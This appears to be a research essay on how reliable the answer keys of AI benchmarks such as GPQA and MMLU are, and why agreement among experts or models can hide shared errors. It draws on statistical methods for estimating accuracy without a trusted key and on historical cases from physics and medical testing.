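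The experts still lead in all of these cases. To eliminate their lead, 31% of the keys would have to be wrong, and every expert would have to choose the wrong keyed answer on all of those questions while the non-experts still guessed. GPQA is therefore good evidence that its experts knew more than its non-experts, but weak evidence of how much more.

More experts per question would narrow the range. In *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of chemical reasoning, eight chemists answered 600 questions without seeing the source papers. They averaged 73.3%, close to GPQA's adjusted figure. On 99.7% of the questions, the recorded answer received the most votes. On 414 questions, two or three chemists missed the recorded answer, and on 321 of those they chose different wrong options. If the key had been wrong and the chemists had known better, they would have agreed on another answer. The key therefore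 probably has few errors that experts would catch, though it could still contain mistakes that most chemists share. GPQA had only two experts per question, so its evidence on this point is much weaker.

### What the Diamond rule removes

GPQA Diamond contains the questions on which both experts matched the key and most non-experts did not. According to the NYU post, it also includes questions on which one expert matched the key and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

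The number of wrong keys this removes again depends on whether experts share the mistakes. The table below shows the results of applying a simplified rule to 1,000 invented questions with the same rates as before. The rule requires both experts to match the key.

| Questions left | Soundly keyed | Wrong keys, if experts know better | Wrong keys, if experts share the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 900 | 100 | 100 |
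| Both experts match the key | 576 | 1 | 49 |
| At most one of three non-experts matches it | 373 | 1 | 41 |
| Share of wrong keys at the end | | 0.2% | 10% |

Keeping only questions where experts agree with the key and non-experts fail almost eliminates wrong keys, provided the experts know the right answer. If they share the key writer's mistake, the error rate ends up where it started. Expert agreement lowers the rate to about 8%, but requiring non-experts to fail is a failure filter applied to people. It raises the rate again because non-experts match sound keys more often than wrong ones.

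*USA* and the leaderboard *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis both give human scores on Diamond of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts. According to the NYU post, 65% is the experts' score on the extended set. The experts' score on Diamond depends on how many questions met Diamond's selection rule despite one expert's mistake. The 34% cannot be a Diamond result, because the non-experts' average is at most 33.3% if no more than one of three matched the key on each question.

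### Checks of GPQA's keys since 2025

The most direct recheck comes from *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a project that built datasets of correct and flawed solutions. Twenty validators, 17 of them with PhDs in a relevant field, went through Diamond. The researchers marked seven of the 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable because the validators disagreed with the question writers. On several of the seven, one of GPQA's original experts had already expressed doubt.

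However, the validators saw each question with a step-by-step solution that GPT-4 had rewritten from the writer's own explanation. They said they were confident in 143 of the other 191 solutions and revised or rewrote 45. For the remaining three, they confirmed only that the rewriting had added no new errors. A validator who starts from the writer's reasoning is less likely to notice a mistake in it, so 3.5% is probably too low.

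The same project had clinicians answer 319 multiple-choice medical questions from MedQA without seeing the key. Two clinicians answered each question, spending a median of 29 minutes, and on 97 questions (30%) neither matched the recorded answer. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were simply hard, had wrong keys, or reflected differences between British and American practice. They had also chosen the questions so that GPT-4 failed 80% of them, and selecting questions that a model fails raises the share of wrong keys. Blind answering is therefore not the only reason the 30% differs from the 3.5%.

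The clinicians could also read GPT-4's answer while they worked, and this seems to have influenced one of them. That clinician matched the key on 45.6% of the first 149 questions and on 57.6% of the rest, which came after the researchers warned the clinicians that the model did poorly on the set. The other clinicians showed no such change. A rater's measured accuracy can depend on what the test shows beside the question, even when the key stays the same.

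Land and Bikel examined GPQA Diamond without experts. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty. When a question's key is correct, stronger models match it more often than weaker ones. If stronger models match it less often, the key may be wrong. Using 114 models as test takers, they flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions they could analyse. They could not analyse questions that every generative model answered alike.

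No expert confirmed those six in Land and Bikel's study. On the other benchmarks, GPT-5.4 combined the opinions of several strong models and judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. Land and Bikel left GPQA out of that check because they thought it needed specialists. Their method also works only if stronger models avoid the wrong answer in the key. If stronger models are more likely to repeat the author's mistake, the question will look sound.

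*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), a report by an independent researcher, gives a much higher figure and claims that at least 26% of Diamond is defective. The report has not been peer reviewed, and language models did much of the checking. Its summary also gives two different minimum error rates for HLE, 47% and 58%. The defects it counts include missing parameters and transcription mistakes, so even if the 26% were right, the share of wrong keys would be smaller.

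Recent models' scores make the claim harder to believe. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 96.3% on Diamond, and Vals AI stopped testing new models on its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard because scores had saturated, with a best result of 95.45%. GPT-6 Astra missed 3.7% of the questions, so e(1 − s), the share of all questions that are defective and that it missed, is at most 0.037. If 26% of the questions were defective, it must have matched the recorded answer on at least 86% of them. That is possible where the model can guess a missing parameter, but unlikely where the recorded answer is false.

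The upper limit on e, the share of keys that are wrong, depends on s, the share of those wrong keys that the model matches. If GPT-6 Astra matches 10% of the wrong keys, at most 4% of Diamond's keys are wrong, and if it matches 70%, the limit is 12%. A model that had memorised the answer key during training would have an s close to 1, so its high score would not be evidence that the keys are right.

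## Why agreement among experts does not show that a key is right

An expert may agree with a key because the expert and the key's author made the same mistake, and the checks on GPQA cannot show how often this happens. Researchers who study measurement distinguish reliability, the degree to which raters or repeated measurements agree with one another, from validity, the degree to which they are right. Cohen's kappa and the share of reviewers who approve a key both measure reliability.

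*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) retells a story that measurement specialists use as a warning. A retired sea captain in Zanzibar fires a gun at noon each day, and he sets his watch by the clock in the watchmaker's window. The watchmaker sets his clocks by the captain's gun. They always agree, but both could be an hour off.

Agreement between experts is still evidence that a key is right, but its strength depends on how their mistakes are related. Suppose two experts each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they err on unrelated questions and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If every question has one tempting wrong option and all their errors fall on it, an agreed answer is right 94% of the time. If they also err on the same questions, they agree on every answer but only 80% of those answers are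 right, so the second expert adds no evidence even though agreement is complete.

### Specialists who were wrong together

Physics has well-documented cases of experts agreeing on a wrong value, because later instruments settled the answers. In 1929 Albert Michelson began a new measurement of the speed of light. He died early in the work, and his collaborators Pease and Pearson finished it with almost 3,000 observations. Over the next few years, other physicists using other methods got nearly the same value. Raymond Birge, who compiled recommended values of the physical constants, reviewed the results and in 1942 recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s. The figure accepted today is about 299,792.5 km/s. Isaac lists the main measurements.

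| Year | Experimenters | Speed of light (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 ± 9 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

(Anderson's 1937 value and Hüttel's include a correction that Birge suggested.)

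In 1957, Birge noted that eight results from six investigators, who used four different methods, had agreed about twice as well as their stated uncertainties implied they should. Each method had its own sources of error, and nobody would expect those errors all to have the same direction and about the same size. His explanation was that an experimenter whose first results are far from the accepted value looks for faults in the apparatus until the result comes close to that value, then stops.

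Birge himself had helped to make the agreement look convincing. He calculated the ±6 in the table by dividing the Michelson team's observations into a "good" group and a "bad" one and taking the spread of the good ones. The spread of all the observations is ±13.3, which puts the modern value only 1.3 standard deviations away.

People who needed the speed of light for practical work exposed the mistake. During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers by timing radar signals, and the official speed gave them distances that were consistently off. Carl Aslakson, who was working on an American radar system for surveying, found a similar discrepancy between his radar distances and distances surveyed on the ground, which did not depend on what physicists expected the speed to be. He checked his equipment and calculations, and as a last resort worked out which speed of light would make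 the two sets match. Mary Jane Camplair, at the Army Map Service, had separately analysed the same discrepancy and arrived at almost the same speed.

A person reviewing an answer key can behave like Birge's experimenter. A chemist who correctly counts 3 stereoisomers of 2,3-dichlorobutane will recheck the working if the key gives 4, but one who mistakenly counts 4 has no reason to. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016), an essay on the history of physical constants, describes the same habit among researchers, who look for bugs mainly when a result surprises them.

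Specialists can also err together because they rely on the same input. In 1912 Robert Millikan calculated the charge of the electron from the motion of charged oil drops in air, using a figure for the air's viscosity. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, report that his result was 0.6% off, or three standard deviations, because the viscosity figure was faulty, and that this took 15 years to emerge. Another physicist who repeated the experiment with the same figure, however carefully, would have reproduced the error. The viscosity figure explains most of the trouble, although physicists often tell the story as one of deference to a famous man. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* finds only two experiments by other methods whose low values seem tied to Millikan's.

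In some cases nobody has found the common cause of a shared error. Six measurements of |η₊₋|, which describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter, were made before 1973 and agreed reasonably well. Henrion and Fischhoff report that later, more accurate measurements differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and that nothing in the experimental procedures explains the difference.

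Astronomers agreed for longer on wrong rotation periods for Mercury. Cook (2017) recounts the history in *Mercury and the bandwagon effect*, drawing on a book by the planetary astronomer Bonnie Buratti. Around 1800 Johann Schroeter concluded that the planet rotates once in 24 hours, and astronomers accepted this for eight decades. In the 1880s Giovanni Schiaparelli concluded that it rotates once per orbit, which was the accepted view for another eight decades. Radar measurements in 1965 showed that it rotates three times in every two orbits. Observers could see Mercury only near the horizon around sunrise and sunset, so they all worked under the same poor conditions.

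These are conspicuous cases, so they can't establish how often specialists err together. Henrion and Fischhoff found more broadly that the uncertainties physicists reported were consistently too small, which they compare to the overconfidence psychologists find in other people. However, the Particle Data Group, which publishes the standard tables for particle physics, describes most of its own histories as a "dull progression" towards greater precision around the early values. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* disputes the word "dull", but it also points out that the published error bars cover only about 68% of the probability, so a fair number of misses is normal. Most agreed values in physics were roughly right, but a question that survives a failure filter is not typical, and its key usually gets far less attention than physicists gave to the speed of light.

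### How screening raters selects for shared mistakes

Researchers and data companies commonly screen raters by giving them questions with known labels and dismissing those who miss too many. In the vaccine study, a single miss on the entrance exam disqualified a rater.

If an exam like this excludes workers for a single miss, and one of its three recorded answers is wrong, then only people who gave that wrong answer can pass. Easy questions like the vaccine team's are unlikely to have wrong keys, but they can't identify specialists.

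A longer exam with some tolerance has a milder form of the problem. Suppose a screening test has 20 questions, two of them with wrong keys, and a pass mark of 17. Two applicants each have a 90% chance of answering any of the 18 soundly keyed questions correctly. One gives the true answer to the other two questions and loses both marks, so this applicant must get at least 17 of the 18 right:

0.9¹⁸ + 18 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁷ = 0.45

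The other applicant shares both of the key's mistakes, so they start with two marks and have a 90% chance of getting the 15 they still need from the other 18 questions. That makes them twice as likely to be hired as the applicant who answers the two miskeyed questions correctly. On average, their measured accuracy is 91% and their true accuracy is 81%. These figures are reversed for the more accurate applicant.

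If half of the applicants share the key's mistakes, two thirds of those who pass will share them. If the company gives those who passed another test of the same kind, the share rises to four fifths. Suppose the company then has its best scorers review new questions. They will approve a new key that contains the same mistake, and the company will find high agreement between its reviewers and its keys. The developer may take this agreement as a sign that the screening worked.

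Lowering the pass mark to 15 helps the applicant who knows better, who then passes 90% of the time, compared with 99% for the one who shares the mistakes. But it also helps weaker applicants. Someone who answers 75% of the sound questions correctly and matches neither wrong key has a 4% chance of passing when the mark is 17 and a 31% chance when it is 15.

These figures assume the worst case, in which the same people share both mistakes. If each mistake is unique to the question's author, hardly any applicant will make it, and the wrong keys will exclude good applicants without favouring any particular kind of bad one.

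### Estimating accuracy without a trusted key

Statisticians have several methods for estimating how accurate raters are when nobody knows the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents one developed for patient records, in which several observers may classify the same patient and the patient's true class is unavailable. The documentation for a current implementation, Toloka's *DawidSkene*, describes the part of the calculation that repeats. Applied to raters, the whole procedure is as follows.

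1. Take the most common response to each question as its provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater's responses with the provisional answers, and draw up a table of how often that rater gives each response when each answer is the true one.
3. Use these tables to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each question. Raters who have done well so far count for more.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

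Suppose three raters, Ada, Ben and Cleo, answer 100 two-option questions. For simplicity, each has a single accuracy instead of a full table. All three agree on 70 questions. Ada disagrees with the other two on 5, Ben on 10 and Cleo on 15. Counting the majority answer as right gives accuracies of 95% for Ada, 90% for Ben and 85% for Cleo.

The odds that a rater is right are now 19 to 1 for Ada, 9 to 1 for Ben and 5.7 to 1 for Cleo. On the 5 questions where Ada disagrees with the other two, the odds in favour of Ben and Cleo's answer are therefore 9 × 5.7 ÷ 19, or about 2.7 to 1. This answer was certain in step 1 and is now only 73% likely to be right. After enough rounds, the accuracies settle at about 96%, 88% and 83%, and the odds in favour of Ben and Cleo's answer fall to about 1.6 to 1. On the 70 unanimous questions, the final odds that the answer is right are about 800 to 1.

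That last figure is open to doubt. If the three raters had learned the same wrong rule and applied it to 10 of the 70 questions, the responses and every estimate would be the same, but each rater's true accuracy would be about ten points lower.

Batchelder and Romney (1988), in *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, came to a similar method from anthropology. It is meant for a researcher who asks members of a group yes-or-no questions about their own culture without knowing the correct answers. Their model assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that informants' responses are independent given the correct answers, and that all the questions are equally hard.

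In the simplest version, each informant knows the answer with probability D, called competence, and otherwise picks yes or no with equal chance. Two informants then give matching responses on a share of questions equal to

(1 + D₁D₂) / 2

The researcher can observe how often each pair matches and solve the equation for the competences. Ada and Ben match on 85 of the 100 questions, Ada and Cleo on 80, and Ben and Cleo on 75. The products of each pair's competences are therefore 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50. Ada's competence squared is 0.70 × 0.60 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84, so her competence is 0.92 and her accuracy is 96%, the same as before.

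Batchelder and Romney then reconstruct the key by a weighted vote, in which each informant's vote has a weight of ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)]. The vote of an informant who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, twice the 1.1 for one who is right 75% of the time. Batchelder and Romney found that relatively small groups of informants are enough to reconstruct a key accurately when the axioms hold.

The method cannot distinguish a key from its exact reverse. If someone swapped every yes and no in the key, each informant's right answers would become wrong and wrong answers right, but the model would fit the responses equally well. Batchelder and Romney suggest choosing the version in which most informants do better than chance, which is a mild assumption but does not come from the data.

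They recommend the model for the knowledge of a "culturally coherent group". If the question is whether a sentence is grammatical, the answer competent speakers agree on is close to correct by definition. But for a question such as how many stereoisomers a molecule has, the method recovers what chemists believe, and someone still has to decide whether they are right.

The method in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) needs only two tests, provided researchers apply both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each person is positive on both tests, negative on both, positive only on the first, or positive only on the second. The shares of a population in these four groups add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent figures, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns: the false positive and false negative rates of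 each test, and the share of people with the disease in each population. The six figures can determine these unknowns if each test's error rates are the same in both populations and the two tests err independently.

Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the Mantoux test misses 3.4% of people with the disease and the Tine test 3.1%, and that 2.7% of the school group and 72% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis. The estimated miss rates were close to those from independent evidence. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a bacterial culture had confirmed, the Mantoux test had missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

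An auditor of answer keys could use the same design. Two reviewers would separately mark each key in two benchmarks as right or wrong, and the calculation would give each reviewer's rates of false alarms and missed errors, along with the share of wrong keys in each benchmark. The benchmarks would need to have different error rates but be equally difficult for reviewers, and such pairs are hard to find. MMLU and HLE differ in both error rate and difficulty for reviewers.

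### What happens when raters err together

All three methods rely on the raters erring independently given the truth, meaning that once the correct answer is fixed, one rater's error does not make another's more or less likely. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example used two skin tests, which is perhaps why the comparison with the cultures is reassuring.

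Batchelder and Romney's equation can give wrong estimates when experts' errors are not independent. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are now each right on 80% of two-option questions. If all their errors were independent, each pair would match on 68% of questions, and the method would correctly estimate 80% for everyone. But suppose Ada and Ben studied under the same teacher and share some mistakes, so that they match on 84%, while Cleo still matches each of them on 68%. The method then estimates 91% for Ada and Ben and 72% for Cleo. If Ada and Ben always gave the same answer, it would estimate 100% for them and 68% for Cleo.

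Pamela Vacek showed in 1985 that Hui and Walter's method, which treats two tests as independent, makes both look more accurate than they are when they tend to be wrong on the same patients. In a benchmark, this bias hurts a rater from outside the shared tradition, because that rater's disagreements count as errors.

The bias isn't always large. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated tests whose errors were related because a third factor influenced both. Ignoring this generally caused little bias, even when the factor's influence was moderate, and adding a term for the relationship to the model worked well where there was bias. The simulations are a fair guide to raters who struggle with the same hard questions. But a shared teacher or textbook can create a much stronger link, since it can lead every rater to the same wrong answer.

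An analyst also cannot always add the extra term. According to *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001), classical methods need results from at least four different tests before the data can determine a model that allows for related errors. The alternative is to supply prior judgments about the tests' accuracy, which for an answer key would usually come from the same experts.

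A small example shows how much depends on the assumption. On a two-option question, three experts, each rated 90% accurate, give one answer. Two outsiders, each rated 75% accurate, give the other. An expert's answer carries odds of 9 to 1 and an outsider's 3 to 1. If all five judged independently, the odds in favour of the experts' answer are

(9 × 9 × 9) ÷ (3 × 3) = 81 to 1

If the three experts all took their answer from one source, their answers count as only one, and the odds are 9 ÷ 9, or even.

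Even a small chance that the experts shared a source greatly reduces the odds of 81 to 1. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they all relied on one source, which is 90% accurate, and that otherwise they judged independently. If the experts' answer is right, the probability that all three give it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9³, or 0.746. If it is wrong, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.0109. Dividing the first probability by the second and allowing for the outsiders gives odds of 7.6 to 1.

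Adding more experts who agree makes the case weaker. With ten unanimous experts instead of three, and the same 10% chance that they share a source, the odds are about 4.5 to 1. Ten people who are each right 90% of the time would all be right together on only 35% of questions if they judged independently, so unanimity suggests that they didn't. Birge's eight measurements of the speed of light also agreed more closely than independent measurements should.

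### Blind solving and raters from different schools

One remedy is to have experts solve each question without seeing the key, as GPQA's team did. Physicists took the idea further when a group at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An outsider secretly altered the rate of the clock that timed the data, and six teams then analysed different parts of the data, each with its own hidden offset added in software. According to Isaac, they removed the software offsets only after every team had finished, and the clock offset only after they had compared results and decided to publish. No team could stop searching for errors once it reached the expected value, because the offsets hid whether its result matched.

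A second solver can check an answer key by recording an answer and the reasoning behind it before learning whether it matches the key. This catches the author's slips and copying errors, and it keeps the reviewer from being swayed by a plausible solution. It cannot catch a mistake that the solver also makes. Two chemists working separately who both remember the multiplication rule for stereoisomers but forget that 2,3-dichlorobutane is symmetric will both count 4 stereoisomers instead of 3.

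Choosing solvers who trained in different places or traditions addresses that problem. When two experts who judge independently agree, the odds are 81 to 1 that they are right. In the example above, their answer would be 9 times as likely to be right as the two outsiders' answer, whereas the agreement of the three experts with one source only made the two answers equally likely. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do better with two experts from separate traditions than with three from one department.

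The history of measuring the speed of light shows the risk of relying on variety alone. The experimenters used four different methods, but they all knew the accepted value. Variety and blinding protect against different errors, so a reviewer needs both.

Raters from different schools are particularly good at exposing unstated conventions. An algebraist who requires every ring to have a multiplicative identity and one who doesn't will disagree about some of MMLU's questions, and a British doctor and an American one may disagree about treatment. Batchelder and Romney's method can help find such splits, because informants who share a single key agree in a recognisable pattern, and a strong second pattern suggests that the single-key model does not fit. A split shows that the answer depends on the school, but not which school is right or whether the question was ambiguous to begin with. Some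 subjects have no second school, since every textbook teaches the same rule. In narrow research areas, such as those that CritPt covers, auditors have had trouble finding even one specialist for each question.

### An index of expertise that needs no key

In *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), Weiss and Shanteau proposed judging raters by how they use the scale. They argue that an expert must be able to tell different cases apart and treat similar cases alike. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index divides a measure of discrimination by a measure of inconsistency.

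Suppose a rater scores three answers out of 10, and scores them again a week later without recognising them. The scores are 2 and 3 for the first answer, 5 and 6 for the second, and 9 and 8 for the third. The averages are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5, which have a variance of 9. The two scores for each answer have a variance of 0.5. One version of the index divides the first variance by the second, which gives 18. A rater who gave 5 to everything would not discriminate between the answers at all, and one who scored at random would be very inconsistent.

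Suppose another rater gives 9 and 8 to the first answer, 5 and 6 to the next, and 2 and 3 to the last. This rater ranks the answers in exactly the opposite order but has the same index of 18. The index can therefore be used to detect a rater who is careless or can't tell the cases apart, but a rater who consistently applies a wrong rule will look like an expert. Weiss and Shanteau call consistency and the ability to tell cases apart necessary for expertise, but that does not make them sufficient.

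The evidence that the CWS index identifies experts is mixed. The 2003 paper reports two studies in which the index separated experts from non-experts. Weiss and Shanteau (2007) found that it did reasonably well in arithmetic when they compared it with measures that use the correct answers, and they report similar results for golf putting. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in descriptions of flying weather. In their first study, the three groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the scores.

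Protocols of this kind also have practical problems. Lee et al. (2012) object that they depend on knowing the answers to the questions that test discrimination, and that repeating questions takes time. The ratio can be calculated without the answers, but someone has to know that the cases differ in the relevant respect. Benchmark questions are also hard to repeat, because a chemist who has spent half an hour on a problem will remember it.

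### The "surprisingly popular" answer

The methods that weight raters by their record need many questions. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that works on a single question. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it is in the minority. Prelec and colleagues prove that this gives the best available answer under assumptions about voters that they consider reasonable, and that choosing the most popular answer or the most confident one can fail under the same assumptions.

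Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia. According to PsyPost, almost everyone expected others to say yes, and noticeably fewer did, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer. People who know the right answer often also know the common mistake, and their predictions reflect it.

The chemistry question could work in the same way. Suppose ten chemists answer it. Seven say 4 and predict that 90% of chemists will say 4. Three remember the symmetry, say 3, and predict that 80% will miss it and say 4. On average, the ten predict that 13% will say 3. Since 30% do, the rule selects 3 even though most of them said 4.

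The result changes if those three don't realise that most chemists will get the question wrong. Suppose they predict that 90% of chemists will say 3. The average prediction for 3 then rises to 34%, which is above the actual share of 30%, so the rule selects 4. The rule therefore needs a minority who know the answer and also know that most of their colleagues don't.

MIT News reports that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence, in tests on state capitals, general knowledge, art prices and dermatologists' diagnoses. This is a useful gain, but most of the majority's errors remained. The rule also needs a reasonable number of people for each question, more than GPQA or HLE had. ChemExplain had enough chemists to try the rule, but the researchers would also have had to ask them to predict their colleagues' answers.

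The rule also fails when nobody in the group has the right answer. In the 1950s, astronomers who believed that Mercury rotates once per orbit would have said so and predicted that their colleagues would say the same. No weighting of their votes could have produced the correct answer, three rotations in every two orbits, unless some of them had already thought of it.

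## Which answers auditors check, and which errors they miss

Comparing experts' answers with a key will not reveal a mistake that every expert shares with the key's author. Many audits can also miss errors because of how auditors choose which keys to recheck. Reviewing a whole test takes a lot of specialist time, so auditors often look only at the questions on which a response disagreed with the key. Errors are most common there, as Guo found with photographs, and the auditors avoid rereading hundreds of questions that are probably sound. For example, the physics reviewers received only the HLE questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed.

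If auditors review only the responses that disagree with the answer key, they miss errors that the model shares with the key's author. The grader marks those responses correct, and nobody checks the question again.

### What a one-sided audit does to a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 100 of its keys are wrong. A model correctly answers 810 of the 900 questions with correct keys. On the other 100, it gives the correct answer 60 times, the same wrong answer as the key 30 times, and a different wrong answer 10 times. An auditor then rechecks every answer marked wrong and makes no mistakes.

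| Key | Model's answer | Questions | Original mark | Rechecked? | Mark after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 810 | Right | No | Right |
| Sound | Wrong | 90 | Wrong | Yes | Wrong |
| Wrong | True answer | 60 | Wrong | Yes | Right |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer as the key | 30 | Right | No | Right |
| Wrong | Another wrong answer | 10 | Wrong | Yes | Wrong |

The model's true accuracy is 87%. It scores 84% before the audit and 90% after, so the audit turns a three-point underestimate into a three-point overestimate. The auditor also finds only 70 of the 100 wrong keys and will report an error rate of 7% instead of 10%.

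In the earlier notation for a group's score, the original score equals true accuracy plus e(s − c), and the audited score equals true accuracy plus es, so the audited score is never too low. But it is further from true accuracy than the original score whenever the model gives the true answer to wrongly keyed questions less than twice as often as it repeats the key's mistake.

A one-sided audit works well if the model rarely repeats the errors in the keys. If the model had matched only 2 of the 100 wrong keys and given the true answer to 88, the audit would have raised its score from 81.2% to 90.0%, close to its true accuracy of 89.8%.

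The audit also favours the model whose errors the auditor used. Suppose a second model is exactly as good as the first, and its answers to the wrongly keyed questions are unrelated to the first model's. It gives the true answer to 42 of the 70 questions with corrected keys, and matches the wrong key on 9 of the 30 that the auditor never saw. Adding its 810 correct answers on the other questions, it scores 86.1%, almost four points below the first model.

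Raters can produce the same effect if a company lets them appeal lost marks, because nobody appeals a mark they didn't deserve. In the invented test of experts and non-experts, appeals would raise the score of the experts who don't share the author's mistakes from 73% to 80%, close to their true accuracy of 79%. The experts who do share those mistakes would go from 79% to 81%, although their true accuracy is 74%.

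### The same shortcut in medical testing

Medical laboratories call this shortcut discrepant analysis. A laboratory runs a new test and a comparison test on every specimen, then uses a confirmatory test only where the two disagree. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) calculates the resulting bias and finds that it usually makes the new test look better than it is.

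*The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) criticised the use of discrepant analysis to evaluate DNA-based tests for chlamydia. The method overstated both sensitivity, the share of infected people a test detects, and specificity, the share of uninfected people it clears. Hadgu's most important point was that the bias remains even if the confirmatory test is perfect. That test can show that an apparent error was correct, but it is never run on specimens that both original tests got wrong, because it is used only when they disagree.

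Some researchers replied that the bias in specificity was small, but Hadgu (2001) disputed this in *Discrepant analysis*. The size of the bias depends on how often the two tests are wrong on the same case. Similarly, for a model and an answer key, it depends on how often both are wrong on the same question.

In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, researchers retested only the specimens on which their new test and the comparison test disagreed. In one group, this raised the new test's measured specificity from 88.6% to 93.6% and the share of its positive results counted as correct from 71.0% to 84.3%. Part of this gain is probably genuine, because the researchers put the comparison test's sensitivity at 88%. But any infections that both tests missed still count as correct negatives.

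Laboratories continued to use discrepant analysis after these criticisms. In *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting*, a study of a chlamydia test in Fiji, researchers did no further testing when the new test and the reference agreed. A systematic review, *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, warns that the method may have inflated published estimates for vaginal swabs.

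### Twelve models against MMLU's answer keys

Liang Yue and Eric A. Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder measured how many known key errors this kind of search can miss. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key.

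The researchers settled 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in every one. The models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other the experts chose an answer that neither the key nor the models had given. Six cases remain unresolved.

One question is about what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumer spending as it subtracts from net exports.

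Unanimous disagreement from these models is therefore strong evidence against an MMLU key, but the search missed most of the known errors. MMLU-Redux had already corrected the keys for 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the twelve models unanimously rejected the original key for only 34 of them, missing the other 51 (60%). Because the rule requires unanimity, it misses an error if even one model repeats the key's mistake or makes a different one.

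The overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next. The models caught 40% of the 85 wrong keys found by the other search. If they caught the same share of all the wrong keys, the 63 they found would put the total at about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. The two searches together found 114, which would leave about 44 undetected.

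This illustrative calculation assumes that Gema and colleagues' annotators had examined all 5,406 questions, which is likely, since 85 wrong keys is about what their whole sample of 5,700 should contain. It also assumes that the errors one search finds are no easier than average for the other to find. But both searches probably find the most absurd keys, so the real total may be higher.

On harder tests, unanimous model answers are a less reliable guide to errors in the key. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each question in several medical benchmarks. Of the unanimous answers, 13.4% differed from the key on MedQA and 79.0% on MedXpertQA, a much harder test. Some of those keys may be wrong, but it would be unreasonable to assume that most are.

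*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three doubtful questions from GPQA Diamond, which found independent evidence that the key was wrong in only one. Another question was ambiguous, and the third repeats a wrong option. When all seven runs agree on an answer that differs from the key, the researchers treat this only as a reason to review the key, because models may misread a question in the same way.

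### What statistical detection finds

Other methods use the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. Land and Bikel, whose item response theory compares strong models with weak ones, describe the chance that a model matches the key with this formula, in which σ is the sigmoid function:

chance of matching = floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

The floor is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, the ceiling is the chance that an arbitrarily strong one does, and the slope controls how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. For example, on a four-option question with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100%, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, a model of ability −2 matches the key 34% of the time and a model of ability 2 matches it 91% of the time. If the ceiling is 0 instead, those rates fall to 22% and 3%.

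Land and Bikel fit every question twice, with the ceiling at 100% and then at 0, and flagged it if the second version fit the responses better. They flagged 874 of 19,164 questions. GPT-5.4, again the judge, classed 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or lacking a clear best answer, against 3% of the unflagged ones. Three per cent of the unflagged questions is about 550, so the method found a little over half of the defects that GPT-5.4 identified.

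A simpler rule ranks questions by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the label. Of the top 200 questions in this ranking, 91.5% were mislabelled, compared with 95% for the full method.

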